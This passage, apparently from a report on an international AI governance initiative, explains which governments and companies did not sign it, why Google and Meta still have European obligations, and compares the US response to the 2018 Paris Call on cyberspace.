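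The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both companies still have duties in Europe, because Google had accepted the European code and Meta has to obey the AI Act without it. The absence of the two governments matters more, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The United States also stayed out at first when France launched an earlier Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, in 2018. It joined three years later.
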